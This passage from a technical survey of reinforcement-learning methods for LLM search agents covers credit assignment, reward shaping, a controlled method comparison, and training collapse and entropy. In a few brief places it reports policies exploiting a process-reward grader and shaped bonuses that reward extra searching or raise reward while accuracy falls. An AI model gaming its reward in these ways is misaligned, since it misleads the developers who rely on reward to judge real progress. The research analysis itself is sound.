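| A | "Curious women's fragrance", finds Britney Spears | "Britney Spears residency", finds her Las Vegas concerts | Las Vegas, Nevada | 0 | −1 |
| B and C | same as A | "Britney Spears birthplace", finds McComb | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1 |
| D | "celebrity perfumes", finds Beyoncé | "Beyoncé birthplace", finds Houston | Houston, Texas | 0 | −1 |

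Rollout A's first search was as good as those in B and C, but it still gets −1 because the model then looked up the wrong thing. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) links this kind of misplaced penalty to unstable training.

Averaging over rollouts partly corrects these errors. Three of the four rollouts made the same first search, with advantages of −1, +1 and +1, so the net effect of the update is to make that search more likely. Over many rollouts, an outcome reward therefore tends to change each step's probability in the right direction, but each update also reflects what happened in the other turns, which adds noise. Better credit assignment mainly reduces this noise, which speeds up learning. This is one reason to expect plain outcome rewards to be hard to beat, at least on short rollouts.

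A *process reward* scores an intermediate step, which is one way to assign credit. Some methods assign credit without process rewards, using only the final reward to give each step its own advantage. Others use process rewards but add them to the rollout's total, so every step still shares one advantage.

### Grading each step with another model

A *process reward model* is a separate network that reads a partial solution and grades its latest step. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a grader on the labels. When used to pick the best of many finished solutions, this grader was right on 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on final answers. They did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions.

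Other researchers soon replaced the human labels with automatic ones. They had a model finish a solution many times from a given step and scored the step by how often the model reached the right answer. In early 2024, DeepSeekMath reported somewhat better results when GRPO used scores for individual steps than when it used one score per solution.

DeepSeek had abandoned step-level rewards by the time it published DeepSeek-R1 a year later. The team found it hard to define where one step of general reasoning ends and the next begins, and harder still to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels were not reliable enough, and people could not label enough steps by hand. The policy also learned to exploit the grader, and retraining the grader to keep up required more resources and complicated the process. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers.

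Search agents avoid part of this difficulty because each search is a natural step, but labels are still a problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* that annotating searches for a process reward model would cost too much because the web is so large and changes so quickly. Most work on search agents has therefore looked for cheaper ways to score a turn.

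### Comparing rollouts from the same point

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, look for moments when several rollouts reached the same state and compare what the model did next. Their method, GiGPO, scores the action at turn $t$ by its discounted return,

$$R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$ and $\gamma$ is at most 1. If $\gamma$ is below 1, a success counts for less the further away it is. GiGPO standardises these returns among the actions taken from one state, then adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

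After their first search, rollouts A, B and C are in the same state. With $\gamma = 0.95$, their second searches have returns of 0, 0.95 and 0.95, which standardise to −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71. Rollout A's bad second search therefore gets −2.41 in total. All four rollouts also started from the same question, so GiGPO compares their first searches too, and A's good first search gets an extra −1, for a total of −2. Comparing actions from a shared state removes the influence of what happened before that state, but not of what happened after the action.

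Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With a 7B model, the average success rate over three random seeds rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 90.8% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to as much as 75.2% on WebShop. The extra calculation took about half a second in a six-minute training step. These tasks suit the method because agents keep returning to the same room or web page, and over 65% of ALFWorld states occurred more than once. A search agent's state includes everything it has retrieved, so exact matches are rarer, and implementations for search have to group states with similar text. If no states match, GiGPO is the same as GRPO.

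Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, create shared states deliberately. Their method, Tree-GRPO, generates a few complete rollouts, then has the model continue again from random points within them. Suppose a new branch leaves rollout A after A's first search, looks up Spears's birthplace and reaches the right answer. Within this small tree, A gets −1 and the branch gets +1. The first search belongs to both, so the two values roughly cancel there, leaving A's later turns penalized and the branch's later turns rewarded.

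Branching also saves compute, since a branch uses about half as much as a full rollout. Two complete rollouts with two branches each give six rollouts for roughly the compute of four. Ji and colleagues measured this benefit separately from that of better credit assignment. With a 3B model, ordinary GRPO averaged 31.8 exact match on four multi-hop test sets. Tree sampling with one advantage per rollout raised this to 33.8, and adding comparisons within each tree raised it to 36.8. Using only the comparisons within trees made training collapse, because a tree of three rollouts gives too noisy a baseline. With seven rollouts per tree, the same method trained normally and scored 34.6. The overall gain was much smaller for a 7B model, from 36.4 to 37.8.

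### Measuring what a search contributes

IGPO, short for Information Gain-based Policy Optimization, measures how much each turn changes the probability that the model gives to the reference answer:

$$r_t=\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid h_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid h_{t-1}).$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference answer and $h_t$ is the text up to the end of turn $t$. The final turn gets the answer's F1 score instead. The calculation needs only one extra pass through the model per turn, according to *A$^2$TGPO* (2026), which builds on IGPO.

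Suppose the model gives "McComb, Mississippi" a probability of 2% at the start of rollout A, 20% after reading about Spears and 5% after reading about Las Vegas. The reward is +2.30 for the first search and −1.39 for the second. IGPO standardises these gains across the group. Each turn's advantage also includes the later turns' scores, discounted by $\gamma$, so the first search still gets some of the credit or blame for what followed.

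These rewards are only as reliable as the model probabilities used to compute them. *CIGPO* (2026) computes the probabilities with a frozen reference model, so the measure does not shift as the policy trains. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the probability after reading the real search results with the probability after reading uninformative ones, which helps separate the documents' contribution from the probability the model would have assigned anyway.

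Another approach is to write down in advance what a good agent should search for. *StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to break questions into parts and write reference queries for each, then rewarded the agent for matching these queries, measured by F1 on the words. But if the reference queries are "Curious fragrance singer" and "Britney Spears birthplace", both of rollout A's searches score 0.67 because each shares two of its three words with a reference, even though the second search was useless. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a more discriminating teacher model, which can see the evidence while it adjusts the penalties. It gave smaller penalties to short queries that checked one fact, and larger ones to long queries that strung together words from the question and the evidence.

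StepSearch also rewards each search based on the documents it returns, rather than the query. The reward is the improvement over earlier searches in how closely the results resemble the documents needed for the answer, minus the share of results the agent has already seen. If A's second search came closer to a needed document, for a gain of 0.15, but one of its three results was a repeat, the reward would be 0.15 − 0.33 = −0.18. Wang and colleagues report large gains over Search-R1, with the average exact match of a 3B instruction-tuned model rising from 0.239 to 0.296 on four test sets. However, they compared their agent with published models trained on different questions, so the gain may not come from the rewards.

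*PROGRESS* (Paul, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a 72B model to write the essential queries and then judge whether the agent's queries match them in meaning and scope. The agent's *coverage* score balances the share of its own queries that matched against the share of essential queries that it covered. Rollout A scores 0.5 on both, so with a weight of 0.2 its bonus is 0.1. Training a 3B model with this bonus gave an average exact match of 39.7 over six test sets, compared with 38.9 for an outcome-and-format reward. On the three multi-hop sets, the share of questions for which the agent retrieved the answer somewhere rose by 6.3 points, but exact match rose by only 1.6 points.

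Many training questions are synthetic, made by replacing names with descriptions, such as "the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious" for Britney Spears. Developers usually discard the original names, but E-GRPO, a method from Zhao, Li and colleagues, keeps them and gives a wrong rollout partial credit if its reasoning mentions them. A correct rollout gets a reward of 1. A wrong one gets $\alpha$ times the number of these names it found, divided by the highest number found by any rollout in its group. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, rollout A gets 0.3 because it identified Spears, while D gets nothing.

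The table below shows what happens to rollout A under the methods that build on GRPO. IGPO's figures use no discount and assume that the answer's probability rose to 90% in B and C, and halved with each search in D. The methods use different scales, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method | First search (good) | Second search (bad) | Answer (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
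| GiGPO | −2.0 | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| Tree-GRPO, within the tree and including the branch's push | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| IGPO | −1.6 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| E-GRPO | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Most of these methods still penalize the good search, though GiGPO and IGPO penalize the bad search more. E-GRPO penalizes the rollout less than the hopeless rollout D, which gets −1.3, but it gives every turn in the rollout the same penalty.

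In Zhao, Li and colleagues' experiments, E-GRPO raised a 7B agent's average on seven question sets from 61.4% to 64.2%. Performance on four harder benchmarks peaked when the weight was 0.3, and at 0.5 the agent did worse than plain GRPO on two of them.

### When a bonus changes the best policy

Adding a bonus for intermediate steps can change what the agent should do to earn the most reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus never does. Choose any function $\Phi$ that scores how promising a state is, called a *potential*, and give each step the bonus

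$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state before step $t$. Over a whole rollout, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF_t=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because everything in between cancels. If the potential is zero once the rollout has ended, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every attempt at the question. The bonuses can't change which policy is best.

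Suppose the potential is the share of needed facts the agent has found, and there is no discount. In rollout A, the potential rises from 0 to 0.5, stays there, and returns to 0 at the end, so the bonuses are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. In rollout B, the bonuses are +0.5, +0.5 and −1. The last bonus in each rollout cancels the earlier ones because the potential returns to 0.

If the training software adds these bonuses to the rollout's total reward, they have no effect under GRPO, because they add the same amount to every rollout and GRPO subtracts the average. They help only if each turn has its own return. If that return is the final reward plus all bonuses from that turn onward, B's three turns get 1, 0.5 and 0. The closer the agent is to the answer, the less credit its remaining turns get. PPO does much the same when it subtracts its value model's prediction from the final reward.

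Most bonuses for search agents are not subtracted at the end of the episode. IGPO's rewards before the final turn add up to the change in the log-probability of the right answer over the search. The agent keeps this amount even if it then answers wrongly, so it can earn more by continuing to search after it knows enough. Even if IGPO subtracted the bonuses, the 1999 guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy would not apply, because IGPO standardises the rewards and takes its potential from a policy that keeps changing. StepSearch's gains add up to the final similarity between the documents the agent has retrieved and those it needs, and the agent keeps these gains too.

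E-GRPO's partial credit can also change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can either attempt an answer that has a 40% chance of being right and otherwise receives no reward, or mention all the hidden names but always answer wrongly. The attempt has an average reward of 0.4, while the wrong answer receives $\alpha$, so the attempt is better at $\alpha=0.3$ but worse at $\alpha=0.5$. This may help explain why the larger weight did worse, although nobody has shown that agents actually made this choice.

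A developer may reasonably want a bonus that changes the best policy. An outcome reward gives full reward for a lucky guess from memory, for example, and the developer may prefer an agent that looks things up. But the bonus is then part of the goal, so total reward can rise without the agent's answers improving.

### A controlled comparison

Most of these papers tested their own method with their own data and settings. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, May 2026) compared a plain outcome reward, in the style of Search-R1, with GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, all rebuilt in one codebase. All four methods used the same 9,000 training questions and a limit of four searches. The test had 4,125 questions from five sets, with four answers per question.

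The experiments used three base models and two formats for calling the search engine. Hermes is a structured format that the instruction-tuned models could already use, while the Search-R1 format uses simple text markers. The table gives the average exact match.

| Model and format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | **49.5** | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
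| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | **45.2** | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4 | **45.4** | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | **41.3** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | **45.5** | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The plain outcome reward came first in three of the five settings. Averaged over all five, it tied with GiGPO at 44.4, followed by Tree-GRPO at 42.6 and IGPO at 38.7. IGPO nearly matched the best result on Qwen3-8B but fell to 29.7 on the base model, where the trained agent made only one search per question. The team thinks the base model's probabilities are too unreliable to show whether a search helped, so IGPO mostly added noise.

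Several of the winning margins are under one point, so the exact ranking means little. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Search-R1 format, doubling the training batch from 32 questions to 64 raised the outcome-only agent's score from 39.6 to 44.9 and moved it from third place to first, while Tree-GRPO fell from first to last. The result for Qwen3-8B with Hermes is more reliable, since the outcome-only agent came first at all five batch sizes. The team also used different learning rates for different methods to prevent collapse, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.

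Other choices affected scores as much as how credit was assigned. Switching Qwen3-8B from the Hermes format to the Search-R1 format lowered the outcome-only agent's score by seven points. Increasing its batch size from 32 to 512, which makes the later updates more off-policy, lowered the score by more than six points. Allowing 32 searches instead of four during both training and testing also lowered it by six, although the agent then searched 5.4 times per question instead of 1.7. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 45,000 different questions instead of repeating 9,000 made some runs smoother but did not produce clearly better agents.

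Agents trained with different methods also searched differently. On 2,000 new questions, Zhao, Ding and colleagues compared each query from the trained Qwen3-8B agents with one the untrained model wrote from the same history. GiGPO's queries found 49.6% of the needed documents, compared with 40.0% for the untrained model's. The other three methods made queries slightly worse. But the GiGPO agent searched only 1.7 times per question, and its final answers were no better than those of the outcome-only agent, which searched twice. The team blames the discount, which favours short rollouts by giving more credit to actions near the end.

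IGPO had the opposite effect. Its agent searched three times per question, and 40% of what it retrieved repeated earlier results. The team suggests that when the final answer is wrong, the rewards for individual searches dominate the update and encourage more searching. The missing repayment would also encourage more searching. But much of the repetition may come from searching for longer, since 36% of the untrained model's results were also repeats when it continued from the same histories. The outcome-only agent's queries were less repetitive than the untrained model's (4% against 8%), even though its reward had no term for repetition.

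### Questions that the agent could not look up

The same study found that much of the earlier work, including Search-R1 and PROGRESS, uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that lacks 295,331 of the documents that support the answers in three standard question sets. Of the 9,000 training questions, 3,321 needed a missing document.

The outcome-only agent answered 1,697 of these questions correctly at least once, presumably often from memory. It got 831 of them right in every rollout, and a group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail produces no update. The other 866, about a tenth of the training set, had both successes and failures, so training rewarded whatever searches happened to come before a correct guess. No method of dividing up the credit can fix this if the final reward has little to do with the search.

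Zhao, Ding and colleagues added the missing documents to the collection and retrained Qwen3-8B. The table shows every agent's exact-match score on the repaired collection.

| Method | Trained on the original | Trained on the repaired version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 43.7 | 49.5 | 5.8 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 47.2 | 3.1 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 49.1 | 5.4 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.6 | 2.1 |

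The team concludes that the collection matters more than the algorithm. That is a little too strong based on these figures alone, because the average gain of 4.1 points is smaller than the 4.9-point difference between the best and worst methods after the repair. But the conclusion clearly holds when the repaired collection is used for testing as well as training. An outcome-only agent trained and tested on the original collection scored 36.2, 13 points below one trained and tested on the repaired version. The gaps in the original collection also hid differences between the methods, which all scored within 1.6 points of each other when trained on it.

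A further test removed the 3,321 unanswerable questions from training. The choice of collection then changed scores by at most about one point, and two of the paper's tables conflict on which collection scored higher. Every method also scored between 1.4 and 4.2 points higher than when trained on all 9,000 questions with the original collection. The agents improved despite having over a third less training data, so the unanswerable questions had been harming training.

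### Credit for finding evidence

In October 2026, Huang, Hou and colleagues reported clear gains from intermediate rewards. Their paper, *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, is unrelated to August's paper with the same main title. They built 14,000 training questions for which every needed passage was in the collection, and recorded which passage supported each part of the answer. They then trained Qwen3-4B under 13 conditions that differed only in the reward or in where credit was assigned.

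Their main signal, evidence coverage, is the share of a question's parts for which the agent has retrieved the supporting passages. A stricter version counts a fact only after the agent has found the facts it depends on. Answer match, which is easier to compute, checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text. They added each signal either to the rollout's total reward or only to the words of whichever query found something new. The agent rewarded only for the outcome had an average F1 of 51.3 over seven test sets.

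| Signal | Added to the total reward | Credited to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.6 | **54.3** |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| Answer match | 52.7 | 53.5 |

The best method keeps each query's outcome advantage and adds an amount that depends on how the query's result compares with other rollouts' results at the same turn. Rollout A's outcome advantage is −0.87 here because this team uses a slightly different standard deviation. Ignoring a length adjustment, coverage credit changes this to −0.62 for the good first query and −1.30 for the bad second one. Training still makes the good query less likely, but the push is about half as strong as for the bad one.

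Most of the gain depends on giving credit to the right query. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the credit among rollouts, so that it often went to a query that had not earned it, the score fell from 54.3 to 52.2 for coverage and from 53.5 to 50.4 for answer match, which is below the outcome-only agent's score.

The other experiment separates credit assignment from sparsity. Using coverage credit only in groups whose answers all scored the same, where the outcome reward gives no signal, raised F1 by 0.8 points. The gain was 2.8 points when it was used only in groups with different scores, close to the 3.1 from using it everywhere. The comparison is imperfect because the total credit the model receives also changes, but it suggests that coverage credit helps mainly by distinguishing good steps from bad ones, and less by providing a signal where there was none.

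The gain came from better searching. On 1,200 separate questions, the agent trained with coverage credit found 32.0% of the evidence on average, while the outcome-only agent found 27.5% with almost the same number of searches. The agent trained with coverage credit was not consistently better at turning a given amount of evidence into a correct answer.

### Where the two studies disagree

The May and October results are mostly compatible. GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO estimate a step's value from final answers or from the model's own probabilities. Evidence coverage instead uses a record of the passages needed to answer each question. This is much better information, but it requires specially built questions. The May study did not test anything like evidence coverage.

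The results come closest to conflicting on answer match and IGPO, two signals that need only the reference answer. Answer match beat the outcome reward by 2.3 points in the October study, while IGPO did worse than it in four of the five settings in the May study. One possible reason is that answer match looks for the answer in the retrieved text and doesn't depend on how well the model estimates probabilities. It also credits only the query that found the answer, while IGPO passes later gains and losses back to earlier turns. The October study also used a smaller model, and in Ji and colleagues' experiments, small models gained the most from better credit assignment.

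Neither study settles whether an easily computed signal for each step is generally worth adding. Huang and colleagues' best gain of 3.1 points is smaller than the five-point change from doubling one batch size in the May study, and they used the same seven test sets to guide some development decisions. They also note that an earlier study by Bowen Jin and colleagues found only limited gains from rewarding retrieval. A fairer test would run both coverage credit and answer match in the May codebase, with the repaired collection and several random seeds for each method.

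## What training collapse looks like

*Training collapse* is a sharp loss of performance during training from which the run does not recover. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a clear case. After 3,600 training steps on mathematics, a 7B model solved 60.8% of the problems in MATH500. By step 4,000 it solved 0.2%, and its score stayed near zero. Its solutions ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

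Once nearly every rollout fails, training is unlikely to recover, because few groups still contain a success. During this breakdown, the model had no differences in reward to learn from in most updates.

Researchers use different criteria for collapse. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as collapsed if its score drops to near zero and doesn't recover. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) stops a run if its validation success rate stays below 1% for five checks in a row. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for a Llama model whose average score under GRPO fell from 52.3 to 51.3 and then to 44.4 over 300 steps. That model could still answer many questions, so it doesn't meet the stricter criteria.

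### Plateaus, overfitting and noise

A run is on a *plateau* when the model has stopped improving but keeps what it has learned. One example is the stable run in which a 14B model did not learn to fix any new software bugs.

In a collapse, the reward on training questions and the score on new questions both fall, whereas in *overfitting* the reward keeps rising while the score falls. A gap between the two can also mean that the model has learned to exploit the reward. Verma's *What Broke & Why* describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

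Noise can look like the start of a collapse. A score near 50% on 500 test questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a three-point drop between two checks could easily be noise. The Llama model's scores are averaged over three sets of 500 questions, so their standard error is only about 1.3 points. Its 7.9-point fall was too large to be noise, but one run isn't enough to tell how often the same settings would lead to a decline.

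### Which signs come first

Besides the reward, trainers watch the size of the gradient, the model's entropy and perplexity, and the length and content of its responses. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is under the model. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1/0.8, or 1.25, and it rises to 2 if the probability is 0.5.

In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) traced how training collapsed in search agents trained with Search-R1's method. At first the reward rose, but the probability the model assigned to correct rollouts stayed flat, although the objective was supposed to raise it. Between about steps 60 and 120, that probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising and the gradients stayed steady, so the usual charts would have looked healthy. After step 120, the probability fell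 steeply, the gradients surged and the reward began to drop.

Entropy rose slowly during the early phases and sharply in the last one. The model began to write meaningless tokens before the collapse was complete. Response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed. Deng and colleagues attribute this sequence to likelihood displacement, in which penalties for wrong rollouts also make correct ones less likely. Other researchers blame numerical differences between the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains the model on them.

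The earliest warning in these runs was a rise in the perplexity of correct rollouts, and the gradient surge came late. Response length is a less reliable sign because it can rise or fall. It stayed flat in these runs, hit the limit in the mathematics run, and quickly grew to over 1,000 tokens for Search-R1 in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### How often runs collapse

Most papers show one or two training curves, which give little evidence of how common collapse is. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues trained Search-R1 ten times. One run had collapsed by step 200, seven by step 500 and nine by step 1,000. If they had stopped at step 200, they would have seen only one of the nine collapses.

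The team was testing a rival system, M-ASK, which had no collapses in ten runs. M-ASK uses one model in five roles, such as searching and summarising. It rewards the search and note-keeping roles for how much each turn improves the F1 score of a provisional answer. Ten runs can't rule out occasional failures, since a system that collapsed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without a collapse. M-ASK also trains with PPO, which Jin and colleagues had found more stable than GRPO. If the Search-R1 runs used GRPO, the algorithm could explain part of the difference.

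Chen and colleagues attribute training collapse to a combination of long rollouts, sparse rewards and irrelevant search results. As evidence, they report that M-ASK's F1 on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, falls from 58.3 to 42.6 without the rewards for each turn. But a run can end with a lower score without collapsing, so this doesn't show that those rewards prevented collapse.

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported more instability when they let agents take up to 32 turns. They retrained four published methods on the same 45,000 questions. Search-R1 and a similar agent, ASearcher, fluctuated but generally improved. The other two methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek, make the model comment on its progress as it searches. AutoRefine peaked midway through training and then declined, ending with an average of less than one search per question. ReSeek's scores dropped toward zero late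 in training. The Search-R1 run lasted only about 340 steps, so the absence of a collapse is compatible with the rates that Chen and colleagues found.

Lee and colleagues think the written comments fill up the context and destabilise long rollouts. This is hard to reconcile with AutoRefine, which ended up barely searching. Lee and colleagues' method, Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning (SARL), moves the comments out of the rollout. After the agent answers, the same model reviews the rollout in a fresh context, and the agent resumes its search if the review finds something missing. The reward includes a bonus for reviews that end in a correct answer and a penalty for those that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The agent uses the reviews only during training.

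SARL improved steadily and averaged 0.429 over ten test sets, compared with 0.345 for the best of the four older methods. But moving the reviews into a separate context was not enough to keep training stable. When the team lowered the weight on the review reward from 0.5 to 0.2, the validation score reached 55.5 and then fell to 42.6. When they replaced the model's verdicts with random ones, the score fell from 46.6 to 41.2 in the last 140 steps.

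### What entropy measures

*Entropy* measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. At one position in the text, it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible token. Suppose the agent has written "Britney Spears" in its second query and is choosing among four words to follow it.

| | birthplace | hometown | residency | perfume | Entropy | Chance that eight samples all say "birthplace" |
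|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.39 | almost 0 |
| Leaning one way | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.94 | 6% |
| Nearly certain | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.17 | 78% |

Entropy is measured here in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives roughly the number of options the model is effectively choosing among, which is 4, 2.6 and 1.2 in these three cases. Training software reports the average entropy over all the positions in a batch.

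The average logarithm of perplexity over everything a model samples equals the entropy. The two differ when a trainer measures perplexity only on selected text, so the perplexity of correct rollouts can show problems that average entropy does not.

### When entropy runs out

*Entropy collapse* is a fall in entropy so large that the model stops exploring. It isn't the same as training collapse, because a model with almost no entropy may keep a good score and just stop improving.

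The best-known account is *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Cui, Zhang and colleagues. They trained eleven models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell almost immediately and kept falling toward zero. After 200 steps, a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains. The team fitted the relation between the test score $R$ and the entropy $H$ with

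$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given model and setup. The formula implies that a model buys performance with entropy and can't score above $b-a$, the value at zero entropy. For a model that starts at 0.4 nats, it predicts that losing 73% of the entropy brings 77% of the possible gain, close to what the team observed.

*Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the training library verl, explains why entropy falls. Rewarding a likely token lowers entropy, and rewarding a rare one raises it. Suppose the model gives "birthplace" a probability of 70% and "hometown" 10%. If training rewards "birthplace" and raises it to 80%, entropy drops from 0.94 to 0.72. If it rewards "hometown" instead and raises it to 20%, entropy rises to 1.05. A trained model samples likely tokens far more often, and they tend to be the better ones, so entropy falls overall. *Revisiting Entropy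 in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the decline.

Low entropy can then remove the training signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a loop in which a model with low entropy gives similar answers to a question every time, so all the answers in a group earn the same reward and the gradient disappears. The paper adds that training can still damage the model after this, because the optimiser carries over momentum from earlier updates and shrinks the model's weights slightly at each step.

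None of this proves that low entropy itself limits performance. A model should become more certain as it learns a task, so Cui and colleagues' formula would fit just as well if falling entropy were only a by-product of learning. Experiments that intervene to keep entropy high provide stronger evidence. Cui and colleagues' two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, limit updates on the tokens that reduce entropy the most. Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. KL-Cov also raised the average score over seven mathematics test sets from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7B model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32B model. An earlier remedy, raising the upper clip limit, reached 38.8 and 47.2.

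*Not All Entropy Is Equal*, from November 2026, gives reasons not to judge a training run by its entropy alone. The GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7B model still solved 71.0% of MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Across methods, the final ranking did not match the ranking by entropy. The run that fell from 60.8% to 0.2% was using Clip-Cov, which is designed to protect entropy, so using such a method does not guarantee stable training.

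A trainer therefore cannot decide when to step in from entropy alone. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with images as well as text, treats a drop in entropy as a failure only if it is sustained and the reward has stopped rising. When both happen, training returns to the last checkpoint before the failure and continues with a lower learning rate and a larger *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for varied output. The paper argues against using a large bonus from the start, because it can stop the model from settling on successful behaviour it has just discovered.

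### When entropy explodes

The opposite failure is *entropy explosion*, in which the model's choices become so random that noise overwhelms the training signal. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that common remedies for low entropy can cause it. Verma found that one search agent's entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two.

Entropy explosion seems to be a particular danger for agents. *EPO* (2025) argues that the main difficulty in training over many turns is uncontrolled entropy rather than low entropy, because the same parameters produce every turn and an update meant for one turn changes all the others. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents on household tasks in ALFWorld and shopping tasks in WebShop. Entropy first fell as the model learned the format for tool calls, then repeatedly shot up and gradually subsided.

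They explain the rise in entropy with the same arithmetic that makes it fall in mathematics. By the end of the first phase, the likely rollouts are the well-formed ones. If training makes these less likely, probability spreads to the other rollouts. In the example above, lowering "birthplace" from 70% to 60% raises entropy from 0.94 to 1.11. The team attributes the good rollouts' loss of probability to a form of likelihood displacement. As entropy rises, rollouts become more varied and interfere with each other less, so the good ones recover until the cycle starts again.

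Li, Im and Li sampled 1,024 rollouts at various points in training and found more repeated sentences, and more choices of product options that were not on the page, while entropy was high. Some of these flawed rollouts still succeeded, so training rewarded the flaws along with everything else in them. In many runs, both flaws persisted after entropy came down.

Most of these entropy spikes did not end in training collapse. The exception was Llama3.2-1B trained with GRPO on WebShop, where reward fell to zero after a spike and the final success rate was 0%. The same model reached 82.6% on ALFWorld with GRPO, and 75.0% on WebShop with GiGPO. GRPO reached 79.7% on WebShop after the addition of a term that trains the model to represent successful and failed rollouts differently. A sudden rise in entropy is therefore a good reason to inspect a run, but not enough to conclude that it has collapsed.

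### Reasoning that ignores the question

A model's reasoning can also degenerate while its entropy looks normal. In *template collapse*, the reasoning still varies from sample to sample but no longer depends on the question. For any question, an agent might write some variation of "I should look up the key facts and check them."

Wang, Gui and colleagues named and studied this failure in April 2026. Their work followed *RAGEN* (2025), which trained agents on small games and described runs in which they fell into repetitive reasoning as differences in reward disappeared and gradients spiked. *RAGEN-2* uses the same testbed but looks for a failure that entropy can't reveal. It starts from a standard identity:

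$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

Here $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ is the reasoning. $H(Z)$ is the total variety of the reasoning across all prompts, and $H(Z\mid X)$ is the variety that remains when the prompt is fixed. The difference, $I(X;Z)$, is the *mutual information*, which measures how much we can learn about the prompt from the reasoning.

Suppose there are two equally common questions and four possible lines of reasoning, A to D, and the model is equally likely to pick any of the ones it uses. The quantities, in bits, are as follows.

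| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Total variety | Variety within a question | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning fits the question | A, B | C, D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Template collapse | A, B | A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Template collapse with more variety | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Trainers usually monitor how much a model's responses to the same question vary. This variation is the same in the first two rows and highest in the third, where the reasoning is unrelated to the question.

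The mutual information can't be calculated exactly for long texts, so the team estimates it with a matching test. For each piece of reasoning, the software computes its probability under the model after each prompt in the batch, then checks whether the prompt that produced it gives the highest probability. "I need to find the singer behind Curious" is far more probable after the fragrance question than after any other, while a stock phrase about checking key facts is about equally probable after all of them. With 64 prompts, random guessing would pick the right one 1.6% of the time. A finer version of the test measures how much more probable the reasoning is after its own prompt than after the average prompt.

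When Qwen2.5-3B was trained without any countermeasure, accuracy on the matching test fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Checking the output format would not have caught the problem either, since some runs kept nearly perfect formatting while mutual information was low.

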